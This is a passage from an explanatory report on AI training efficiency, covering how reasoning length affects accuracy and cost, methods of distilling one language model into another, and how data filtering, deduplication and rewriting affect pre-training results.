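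Longer reasoning is also less reliable on larger problems. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on simple tasks of adjustable length, such as adding a list of numbers or checking whether brackets match. The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with length. On addition, it fell by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 26 extra numbers with the smallest model and every 364 with the largest. If both had started near 100% and fallen toward zero, the smallest model would have added 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest about 76%.

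Doubling a model's parameters made the list it could handle only about 1.6 times longer. Larger models also used about as many tokens as smaller ones to reach a correct answer, and each of their tokens takes more computation. Newer models can still use fewer tokens than older ones, as Epoch AI found, because developers can train them to reason more concisely.

More thinking can also lower accuracy. Laber and colleagues cite several studies using mathematics and logic problems in which accuracy fell as the chain of reasoning grew, or rose to a peak and then fell. Researchers call stopping short of the best length underthinking and going past it overthinking. A model may find the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one, and a longer chain gives it more chances to make a mistake.

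Longer answers may be wrong more often partly because models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them, even if the extra reasoning helps. To measure the effect of length itself, researchers have to vary it on the same problems. A developer can do this for each kind of task and set the length limit near the point where accuracy peaks.

### Who pays

A developer pays for training once but pays for longer thinking on every answer. Suppose it could get the same improvement either by spending $100 million more on RL or by having the model think three times as long, which raises the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 3 cents. RL becomes the cheaper option after 5 billion answers. A company with a huge number of users has a strong reason to keep paying for RL even when the returns are poor.

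Customers who pay by the token pay more when a model thinks longer. Handy AI gives Composer 2.5's standard price as $2.50 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-token answer costs a quarter of a cent and a 100,000-token answer costs 25 cents. That is cheap for fixing a serious software fault but expensive for a casual question. With a flat monthly subscription, the company pays for the extra tokens unless it limits use or raises the price, and few people who pay $20 a month would pay $2,000 for a model that thinks 100 times longer. If costs keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, that $2,000 would fall to $20 in two to three years.

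## What can distillation pass from one model to another, and at what cost?

Once a capable model exists, developers can use it as a teacher to train other models more cheaply. The student may be a smaller model that costs less to run, or a rival company's model. In the three main methods, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every token, imitates answers the teacher has written, or writes its own answers for the teacher to score.

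### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary pre-training, the text supplies one correct token at each position. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token instead. After "The capital of Australia is", the text contains only "Canberra", but a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and "banana" almost nothing. The student then learns that "Sydney" is a much more plausible mistake than "banana", as well as learning the correct answer.

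Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At each position it is

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(a) · log(T(a) / S(a))

T(a) and S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token a, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The sum is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Researchers call this direction, with the teacher first, forward KL. Developers can raise a setting called the temperature, which flattens both sets of probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students without flattening.

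This method requires the teacher's probabilities, and it is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. A developer can get these probabilities from its own models and from open-weight ones, but a company that sells access to a closed model usually returns little more than the text.

### Imitating written answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs only the teacher's text. The teacher writes answers, and training raises the student's probability for each token in them by minimising −Σ log S(yₜ), where S(yₜ) is the student's probability for the token at position t. Because each token the teacher writes is a random draw from its probabilities, training on enough text leads to the same result as matching those probabilities directly, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *On-Policy Distillation*.

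The student learns only from situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. The problem is worst in long answers. Students can also pick up a teacher's confident style without its accuracy.

### Scoring the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher only reads it. Each token gets the score

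r = log T(y) − log S(y)

where y is the token the student wrote. Suppose the student gave a token a 40% chance and the teacher would have given it 4%. The score is log(0.04/0.40) = −2.3, and training makes the token less probable. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher 60%, the score is +1.1, and training makes it more probable. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but here each token has its own score. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer either.

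Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A 4-billion-parameter student treated it as an arithmetic problem and got it wrong. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

Training on these scores reduces the reverse KL, KL(S ‖ T), which has the student's probabilities first. The direction matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly and has to compromise. Here is an invented example with three possible tokens:

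| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | | |
| Student that spreads its choices | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Student that settles on A | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to something the teacher often writes, so it favours a student that spreads its choices. Reverse KL penalises writing things the teacher rarely would, which favours a student that settles on one of the teacher's likely answers. PKU ML Agent Group's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes forward KL as covering all of the teacher's possibilities and reverse KL as seeking its most likely ones. On a mathematics problem with two good methods, a student that reliably uses one is usually better than a student that tries both and often writes nonsense.

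Reverse KL makes the student's answers less varied. It also can't teach the student anything the student never writes, because the teacher scores only the student's own text. Developers therefore often start by training the student to imitate prewritten answers, then switch to on-policy distillation.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek used plain imitation. It fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1, without any reinforcement learning on the students. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores with R1's:

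| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

By comparison, ByteDance used DAPO to train a Qwen2.5 base model the same size as the largest student, and it reached only 50% on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning alone.

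The extra training took little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the examples total around 4 billion tokens. One pass over them takes a 32-billion-parameter student about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1. This excludes the student's own pre-training and the compute R1 used to write the examples.

The 32-billion-parameter student needs much less memory than R1 but does almost as much arithmetic per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The 14-billion-parameter student does less than half as much arithmetic per token as R1 and keeps 87% of its AIME score. Smaller students lose much more. The smallest scores 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, though it still does well on MATH, where most of the problems are easier.

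Imitation also has diminishing returns. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 problems with answers from a reasoning model. The fine-tuned model reached 60% on AIME 2024. The company extended the trend to estimate that reaching 70% would take about 2 million problems.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

A better teacher can produce a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues found this in pre-training experiments, using teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. As they improved the teacher, the student improved at first, then stopped improving and eventually got worse.

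Researchers call this the capacity gap. A better teacher's probabilities are harder for a small student to reproduce, and at some point the difficulty outweighs the benefit of better guidance. An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), gave the rule that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the size of the student. By that rule, a 4-billion-parameter student should learn from a teacher with about 10 billion parameters.

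The rule came from old, small models, and size is only a rough guide to a teacher's usefulness. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and the amount of text it had seen affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a large teacher with little training could be as useful as a small one with a lot. The important difference is how much better the teacher is at learning than the student, which depends partly on size.

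Their scaling law also shows when distillation saves compute in pre-training. If the developer already has a teacher, or will use it for many students, distillation beats ordinary pre-training up to an amount of student compute that grows with the student's size. If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, training the student directly is a better use of the compute. With enough text and compute, ordinary pre-training always does at least as well, so distillation produces a good small model faster but doesn't raise the limit on how good it can be.

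These results concern the prediction of ordinary web text, so they may not apply to reasoning. R1 uses about 25 times as many parameters per token as its smallest student, which is ten times the ratio in the 2023 rule. That student still learned to solve over a quarter of the AIME problems. It might have learned more from a smaller teacher, but we can't tell from the scores in the table.

### Is on-policy distillation cheaper than reinforcement learning?

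On-policy distillation should teach a student model more per answer than RL does, because the teacher model scores every token, while RL gives a single reward. The Qwen3 Technical Report compares the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned to imitate a teacher and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. From that starting point, RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in about 1,800.

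Thinking Machines found that on-policy distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than further imitation, depending on whether the compute used to generate the teacher's examples is counted. The company also claimed that it took 50 to 100 times less compute than RL. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* that this second figure comes from needing 7 to 10 times fewer training steps, and that the company didn't publish separate GPU-hours for the two methods. They searched 406 recent papers on on-policy distillation and found none showing that it used fewer FLOPs than GRPO when the teacher was at least as large as the student.

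They therefore ran the comparison themselves, starting with the cost of each token the student writes. Under GRPO, the student needs 2 FLOP per parameter to write the token, 2 to recompute its probability and 6 to update the parameters, which makes 10. Distillation needs all of that plus 2 FLOP for each of the teacher's parameters, because the teacher has to read the token. For a student with 4 billion parameters:

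| Method | FLOP per token | Compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10 × 4 billion = 40 billion | 1 |
| Distillation, 4-billion teacher | 40 billion + 2 × 4 billion = 48 billion | 1.2 |
| Distillation, 8-billion teacher | 40 billion + 2 × 8 billion = 56 billion | 1.4 |
| Distillation, 32-billion teacher | 40 billion + 2 × 32 billion = 104 billion | 2.6 |

With the 32-billion-parameter teacher, distillation saves compute only if the student can learn the same amount from less than 38% as many tokens.

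GRPO generally reached higher accuracy than distillation for the same compute when Qwen3 students with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on mathematics and code at matched settings. The teachers for distillation were finished Qwen3 reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. The difference was largest in code, where GRPO brought a 4-billion-parameter student to 46.4% with 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. When distilled from the 32-billion-parameter teacher, the same student peaked at 28.7% after more than 100 times as much compute.

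Liu and colleagues found that GRPO did better than distillation even on the kind of problem where distillation should have its biggest advantage. They used problems that the student had failed 32 times in a row and the teacher solved more than 60% of the time, then tested on new problems of the same kind. GRPO has almost nothing to reward on such problems, but a student that fails 32 times in a row may still succeed occasionally, and GRPO generates many more attempts than that during training.

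Students distilled from an outside teacher scored about the same on separate competition problems, 15% to 18%, whichever set of problems they had trained on. This was true even when they had trained on problems that neither they nor the teacher could solve. The students seem to have learned the teacher's general way of working more than the solutions to particular problems.

The students also wrote longer and longer answers until they hit the maximum length, which made each training step use more compute. Changing the learning rate, the batch size, the starting model or the training software didn't change the overall result. But with one answer to each problem instead of eight, distillation from an outside teacher beat GRPO in mathematics, though this advantage disappeared in code and when the researchers trained on several subjects together.

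### A model's own checkpoint as its teacher

The results were very different when the teacher was a version of the student that had already been through GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter base model with GRPO until it scored 33.9% on the competition problems, then went back to the untrained base model and distilled the trained version into it:

| Way of reaching 33.9% | Compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) |
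|---|---|
| GRPO, eight answers per problem | 10.1 |
| Distillation, eight answers per problem | 1.62 |
| Distillation, one answer per problem | 0.2 |
| GRPO plus distillation with one answer per problem | 10.3 |

Distillation took about 6 times less compute with the same number of answers per problem, and about 50 times less with one answer per problem. GRPO can't use just one answer, because a group of one always gives an advantage of zero. The last row matters most for a developer with a single subject, because distillation needs an existing teacher, and once the teacher exists, the developer already has the model it wanted.

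Larger teachers trained with GRPO scored higher themselves, but their students ended up no better. Students' scores were unstable when their teachers were already reasoning models before GRPO. One student rose to 38.7% and then fell to 26.0%, and another dropped to 6.6%, below where it had started.

I don't think these results refute the Qwen3 figures. The researchers tested only the standard form of on-policy distillation, on small students, and several newer variants might do better. They count FLOP because GPU-hours also depend on the software and the chips. But Thinking Machines points out that FLOP overstates what the teacher costs to run in practice, since a GPU can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time. A developer concerned about its bill could therefore reasonably prefer GPU-hours. The study does show that marking every token doesn't guarantee a saving, and that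 the choice of teacher matters a great deal.

### Merging specialists

Distilling a model's own checkpoints becomes useful when there are several. A developer can train one copy of a base model with RL on mathematics and another on code, but neither copy is good at both. The developer then distils the two specialists into a fresh copy of the base model. This student answers a mixture of mathematics and code problems, and each specialist scores the answers in its own field.

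For a 4-billion-parameter model, training the two specialists took 10.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and merging them added 0.55 × 10¹⁸, or about 5%. The merged model matched both specialists. In total, this method used 42% less compute than running GRPO on both subjects together and reached the same accuracy. With four subjects (mathematics, code, factual knowledge and following instructions), merging added 8% to the compute used to train the specialists, and the total compute saving was 31.6%.

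Joint GRPO did not catch up with the merged models within the compute Liu and colleagues gave it. A student trained by a single outside teacher, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, did far worse than either. Its score fell to 0% in all four subjects, although its teacher was the strongest model overall.

Merging also makes the work easier to organise. Training on code needs a safe place to run programs, while training on mathematics needs only an answer checker, and the best settings differ too. Separate teams can train their specialists at the same time and combine them at the end. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two of the leading open-weight models, were built this way, although their developers haven't published a comparison of its cost with that of joint training.

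### Why familiar teachers work better

A student's own checkpoint has an advantage as a teacher because it writes in much the same way as the student. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity by counting how many of their 64 most likely tokens the teacher and student shared at each position. They then compared ordinary on-policy distillation with a simpler version in which the student writes all its answers before training and learns from those same answers throughout.

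The simpler version did better in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs and trained up to 11.4 times faster. In one pair with an overlap of 62.5%, a 1.7-billion-parameter student started at 9.0% on recent mathematics contests. It reached 26.2% with ordinary on-policy distillation and 39.8% with the fixed answers, compared with the teacher's 47.5%. In a pair with an overlap of 89.3%, both versions reached 74.1%.

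Zhao and colleagues think that the student's answers get longer during ordinary on-policy distillation and drift away from anything the teacher would write, which makes the teacher's scores unreliable. The fixed answers are shorter and stay closer to how the teacher writes.

This would explain much of what Liu and colleagues saw with outside teachers, including the runaway length. It also suggests that their comparison with GRPO might have been closer with fixed answers. *An RL View of OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also supports reusing answers, since continued training on old answers matched ordinary on-policy distillation using only the first quarter of its batches.

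Students may also learn well without having every token marked. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, trained students on a single token from each answer, about 0.05% of the total in some runs. Training on a randomly chosen token improved mathematical reasoning with all nine pairs of models they tried. Training on the token with the most extreme score usually worked at least as well as training on every token.

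### Catching up with the frontier

Distillation from a rival's model matters most to developers with less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that distillation probably couldn't close a tenfold compute gap, although it might shrink it by a factor of several. For example, if distillation made a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute four times as efficient, that lab would have the equivalent of 40% of its rival's compute.

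The evidence for "several times" is thin. Results from R1's students imply a saving of several times on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude on MATH, so the size of the saving depends heavily on the test. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, but other parts of its training may explain some of that gain. Another clue is that people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini in only 56% of direct comparisons, though OpenAI's small models often do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

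Developers can collect a lot of training data from another company's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. That is enough to noticeably improve a model's post-training. But Epoch AI expects these companies to still need their own large-scale RL, because an agent has to learn from its own trial and error in many environments.

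Leading companies can limit copying by keeping their best models private or by hiding the models' reasoning. OpenAI found that student models learn more from exact reasoning traces than from summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). But hiding the traces doesn't fully prevent distillation. In *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model on only the actions of a larger open model raised its success rate on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate everyday apps, from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the larger model's reasoning raised it to 35%.

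The best open-weight models remain close behind the best publicly available closed models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed them by about three months and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, by about six. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

We would expect a short lag if developers copied each new model soon after its release, but the lag doesn't show that they did, because these companies also do their own research, read each other's papers and run their own RL. The comparison also leaves out models that the leading companies haven't released, which outsiders can't distil from. A lab that relied entirely on copying would have to wait for each release and then train its own model, so it would stay at least a few months behind.

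### Students that surpass their teachers

Some students end up better than their teachers, so copying alone can't explain every result. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a model's own checkpoint, the 4-billion-parameter student peaked at 35.8%, while its teacher scored 33.9%. A student from the Olmo 3 family reached 51% with a teacher that scored 40.0%, and the researchers don't know why. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter student learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher and surpassed it on AIME 2025. Some of their best students moved further from the teacher's probabilities during training, so they were not just copying it more closely.

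Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, found a way to do this deliberately. They use two versions of a small teacher, from before and after RL, and score each token of the student's answer by how much RL changed its probability:

r = log T_after(y) − log T_before(y)

Suppose RL raised a token's probability in the small model from 10% to 30%, while a stronger student already gives it 50%. Ordinary on-policy distillation would score the token log(0.30/0.50) ≈ −0.5 and push the student's probability down toward the weaker model's 30%. The new method scores it log(0.30/0.10) ≈ +1.1, because RL made the token more likely. A penalty limits how far the student moves from its starting point.

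The difference was clear with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 after RL. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 56.7% to about 50%, while the new method raised it to 63.1%. A 4-billion-parameter student that began far ahead of the teacher, at 72.5%, still rose to 77.6%.

The transfer also took little compute. A 1.7-billion-parameter student went from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight GPUs, while another project that ran RL on the same model used 32 GPUs for at least a week to get a similar result. The four hours don't include the small teacher's own RL. But Feng and colleagues also compared the two methods on the 7-billion-parameter model, with the same number of RL steps in each, and found that training the small model and transferring the change gave better accuracy for less compute than running RL on the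 larger one.

This may be the most valuable use of distillation for a company at the frontier. The company could run RL on many small models, or on separate specialists, and distill what they learn into its largest model. The new ability would still come from RL, but distillation would transfer it using less compute. The students in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters and were tested on mathematics contests, so nobody yet knows how much of the saving would remain in a model hundreds of times larger.

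## How much does better training data add?

Developers can also improve training data other than a teacher's answers. In controlled comparisons, a model trained on better data can reach the same score with several times less training. The size of the reduction depends on the developer's compute budget and choice of tests.

### What "quality" means

It is hard to tell from reading a text how much a model will learn from it, so researchers measure data quality by experiment. They train identical models on different versions of the data, for the same number of tokens, and see which model does best. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a public competition. It supplied 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, along with fixed training code and 53 tests, so entrants could change only the data.

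Small models are a fairly good guide to how well training data will work in larger ones. Across ten ways of preparing the data, scores from 1.4-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with scores from 7-billion-parameter models. The correlation was still 0.84 for 400-million-parameter models, which take 26 GPU-hours each to train, compared with 3,700 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Li and colleagues found that people's judgments were of limited use for picking good training text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found a case in which neater-looking text trained worse models. They had two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, turn web pages into mathematics problems with solutions. Every Qwen 3 output they checked had both parts, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution, yet SmolLM2's text trained better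 models. The researchers blame repetition in Qwen 3's text, since 7,619 of 10,000 outputs opened with exactly the same label.

### Removing duplicates

A program first has to extract the text from each web page and leave out the menus and adverts. Li and colleagues raised a small model's average score from 20.7 to 24.1 just by replacing Common Crawl's own extracted text with the output of a better extractor.

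The next step is to remove copies, because the same page often appears on many sites and in many monthly snapshots. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used MinHash, a method that also catches near-copies. It breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If two pages share a fraction s of their sequences, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. That is 5% for pages that share half their sequences, 77% for three quarters, and more than 99.9% for nine tenths.

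Removing fewer duplicates sometimes produced a better model. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the model. Removing them only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and produced a clearly better model.

To find out why, the researchers looked at a snapshot from 2013 in which the stricter method had deleted about 90% of the text. A model trained on the deleted text did better than one trained on the text that was kept. The kept pages had more adverts and lists of keywords, probably because nobody copies such pages, while good pages turn up again in later snapshots. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies.

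### Filtering with a classifier

Developers then score the remaining pages and keep the best. Phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, was an early success. For its training data, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code files for their value to a beginner. They trained a small classifier on these ratings and used it to filter the rest of a collection of 35 million files. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, a 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered code levelled off at 12.2%. A model of the same size trained on the filtered code reached 17.7% with less than half as many training steps, and 20.1% when the researchers added textbooks written by GPT-3.5.

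The finished phi-1 scored 50.6%, while StarCoder, which is twelve times larger and was trained on a trillion tokens, scored 33.6%. But phi-1 scored only 29% before a final round of fine-tuning on exercises in the same format as the test. GPT-3.5 wrote those exercises, so a good deal of phi-1's performance also comes from distillation. The comparison of filtered and unfiltered code is better evidence of the filter's effect.

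Penedo and colleagues applied the same idea to general web text. They had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings. Keeping only pages with a predicted rating of at least 3 reduced the data from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, a set called FineWeb-Edu. They then trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one on 350 billion tokens of the unfiltered data and the other on 350 billion tokens of the filtered data. Filtering raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science.

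Li and colleagues compared several kinds of filter and got the best results from fastText, a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of words. The choice of examples used to train it made a large difference. A 7-billion-parameter language model averaged 35.7 on 22 tasks when the classifier's examples of good text came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they came from answers to instructions and popular posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. On this scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Keeping the top 10% of pages also worked better than keeping the top 20%.

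A model trained on 280 billion tokens of the resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 50.8% on MMLU, while a model of the same size trained on as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. A longer run that added mathematics and code reached 64%, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less compute. The comparison with Llama 3 is weaker evidence about the effect of data, because Meta's training recipe also differed.

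These filters favour some uses of a model over others. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting social media and ordinary web pages. MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions, so a filter that selects educational text will seem most effective on benchmarks like these.

Newer filters are designed to discard less text. *FLUX* (2026) describes deleting the bad lines from a page instead of rejecting the whole page. The resulting dataset kept more text and produced better models than the two datasets used for comparison.

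### Mixing sources

Developers usually combine web text with books, Wikipedia, code and scientific papers. Li and colleagues tested a standard mixture in which these sources made up a third of the training text. Adding them raised the average test score by 2.2 points with a lightly filtered web dataset and by 1.4 with a better one, but lowered it by 1.2 with the strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline. The strict filter had probably already selected the web pages most like these sources, so the added text displaced better text. However, few of the tests covered mathematics or code, and the researchers still added special collections of both for their final model.

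### Rewriting web text

A developer can have a model rewrite a badly written page instead of discarding it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to measure how much this adds. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages, either in a clear style like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers. They then fitted a scaling law of the same form as Chinchilla's to each mixture of original and rewritten text, holding model size fixed. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

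With larger amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on web text alone. Training only on textbooks that a model wrote from keywords or outlines, rather than from a source text, was clearly worse.

A large speed-up can correspond to a small change in loss. With five times as much text, the part of Chinchilla's loss that comes from limited data would fall from 0.075 to 0.042, so a fivefold speed-up at that scale would lower the loss by about 0.033. Kang and colleagues also started from unfiltered web pages, and an ordinary filter might have produced part of the gain with much less compute.

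Niklaus and colleagues compared rewritten text with filtered text. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 tests. A model with only 1 billion parameters did the rewriting in these runs:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highly educational web pages | 11.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 13.8 |
| Pages rewritten as tutorials | 12.3 |
| Half tutorials, half educational pages | 14.3 |
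| Half tutorials made from poor pages, half educational pages | 13.0 |
| Pages rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.2 |
| Half mathematics problems, half educational pages | 15.3 |

The fifth row is the most useful for a developer short of good text, because training on rewritten versions of pages that a filter would throw away gave better results than training on more of the good pages. Scores varied by less than half a point when the researchers repeated runs with different random seeds, so most of these differences are real.

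Some of the gain comes from the form of the rewritten text. Rewriting pages as tables with a question and answer raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the average across 12 tests. But models trained on the rewritten text scored lower than those trained on DCLM-Baseline on tests of everyday common sense. The choice of measure may also explain why the two studies recommend different proportions of rewritten text. Kang and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary text and found that about 30% was best, while Niklaus and colleagues used question-answering tests and found that 60% to 80% was best.

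Rewriting doesn't need a strong model. Mathematics problems written by a 27-billion-parameter model gave a score of 14.8, slightly below the 15.3 from those written by the 1-billion-parameter model. Niklaus and colleagues could therefore produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, whereas an earlier project that used a 70-billion-parameter model needed about 352,000 GPU-hours to produce 400 billion. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also reports that the choice of rewriting model matters little, and that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on its rewritten text beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on an older synthetic dataset. DatologyAI, the company behind *BeyondWeb*, sells data curation, so it had a commercial reason to publish a favourable comparison.

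### Strict filters and large budgets

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to train on the same pages again and again. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied this trade-off with a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The rules behind RefinedWeb, a well-known filtered dataset, keep 13% of the sample, and DCLM-Baseline's full procedure keeps 2.1%. If a model trains on 10 billion tokens in total, it goes through each version this many times:

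| Version | Tokens left | Passes needed for 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 670 million | 15 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline's procedure | 14 million | 710 |

The unfiltered text produced the worst models when compute was low. Given enough compute, models of at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on the output of any of the five filters the researchers tried. A 15-million-parameter model did better with most of the filters than without filtering, however long it trained.

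Large models could learn even from junk text. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it did without them. Shuffled text still carries some information, since shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" next to "Paris" more often than chance would. Fluent but false text should do more harm, though in a small check of Common Crawl, pages that supported a correct exam answer far outnumbered pages that contradicted it.

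The researchers predict that, for the whole 240-trillion-token collection, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP they give for the largest current pre-training runs. The prediction is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens. Filtering is therefore still worthwhile at today's scale, and the result is mainly a reason for developers to loosen their filters as compute budgets grow.

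A developer with less compute should filter its data more strictly. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a candidate pool of 16.2 trillion tokens, far more than the project had the compute to train on. The developers made their filters stricter than for their previous model and saved the hardest material for the later stages of training.

### Repeating a fixed stock of text

Repeated text loses value gradually. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues estimated how much new text a repeated dataset is worth:

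D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15.4. Four passes mean three repeats, which gives D′ = 3.7U, almost as much as one pass over four times as much text. Forty passes are worth only about 15 times the text, and adding more passes can't raise that above about 16 times.

This formula doesn't allow for the harm that too many passes over the same data can do. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on just 200 million tokens and found that after a certain number of passes, the models got worse at predicting new text. Making the models larger eventually had the same effect. The researchers wanted to know how to prevent this because the compute used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by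 about 3%.

Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero and so discourages the model from memorising its training text. The best value was up to 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept improving, and the fitted curve approached a loss of 3.43.

They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Three 300-million-parameter models together did better than the 3.43 they had predicted for a single model of unlimited size. With better settings, the limit for very many small models fell to 3.27. The researchers suggest that separately trained models pick up different patterns from the same text.

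Combining larger models with averaging matched the standard method's limit with 5.17 times less data. That figure compares fitted limits, which would take unlimited compute to reach, but much of the benefit remains at a practical size. A single model distilled from eight models of the same size kept 83% of the gain from averaging. In a separate test on mathematics text, averaged models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained in the usual way on 73 billion.

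Rewriting documents can also get more out of a fixed amount of training data. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes having a model rewrite every document several times, then training on the originals and the rewrites together.

### Does training on model output ruin a model?

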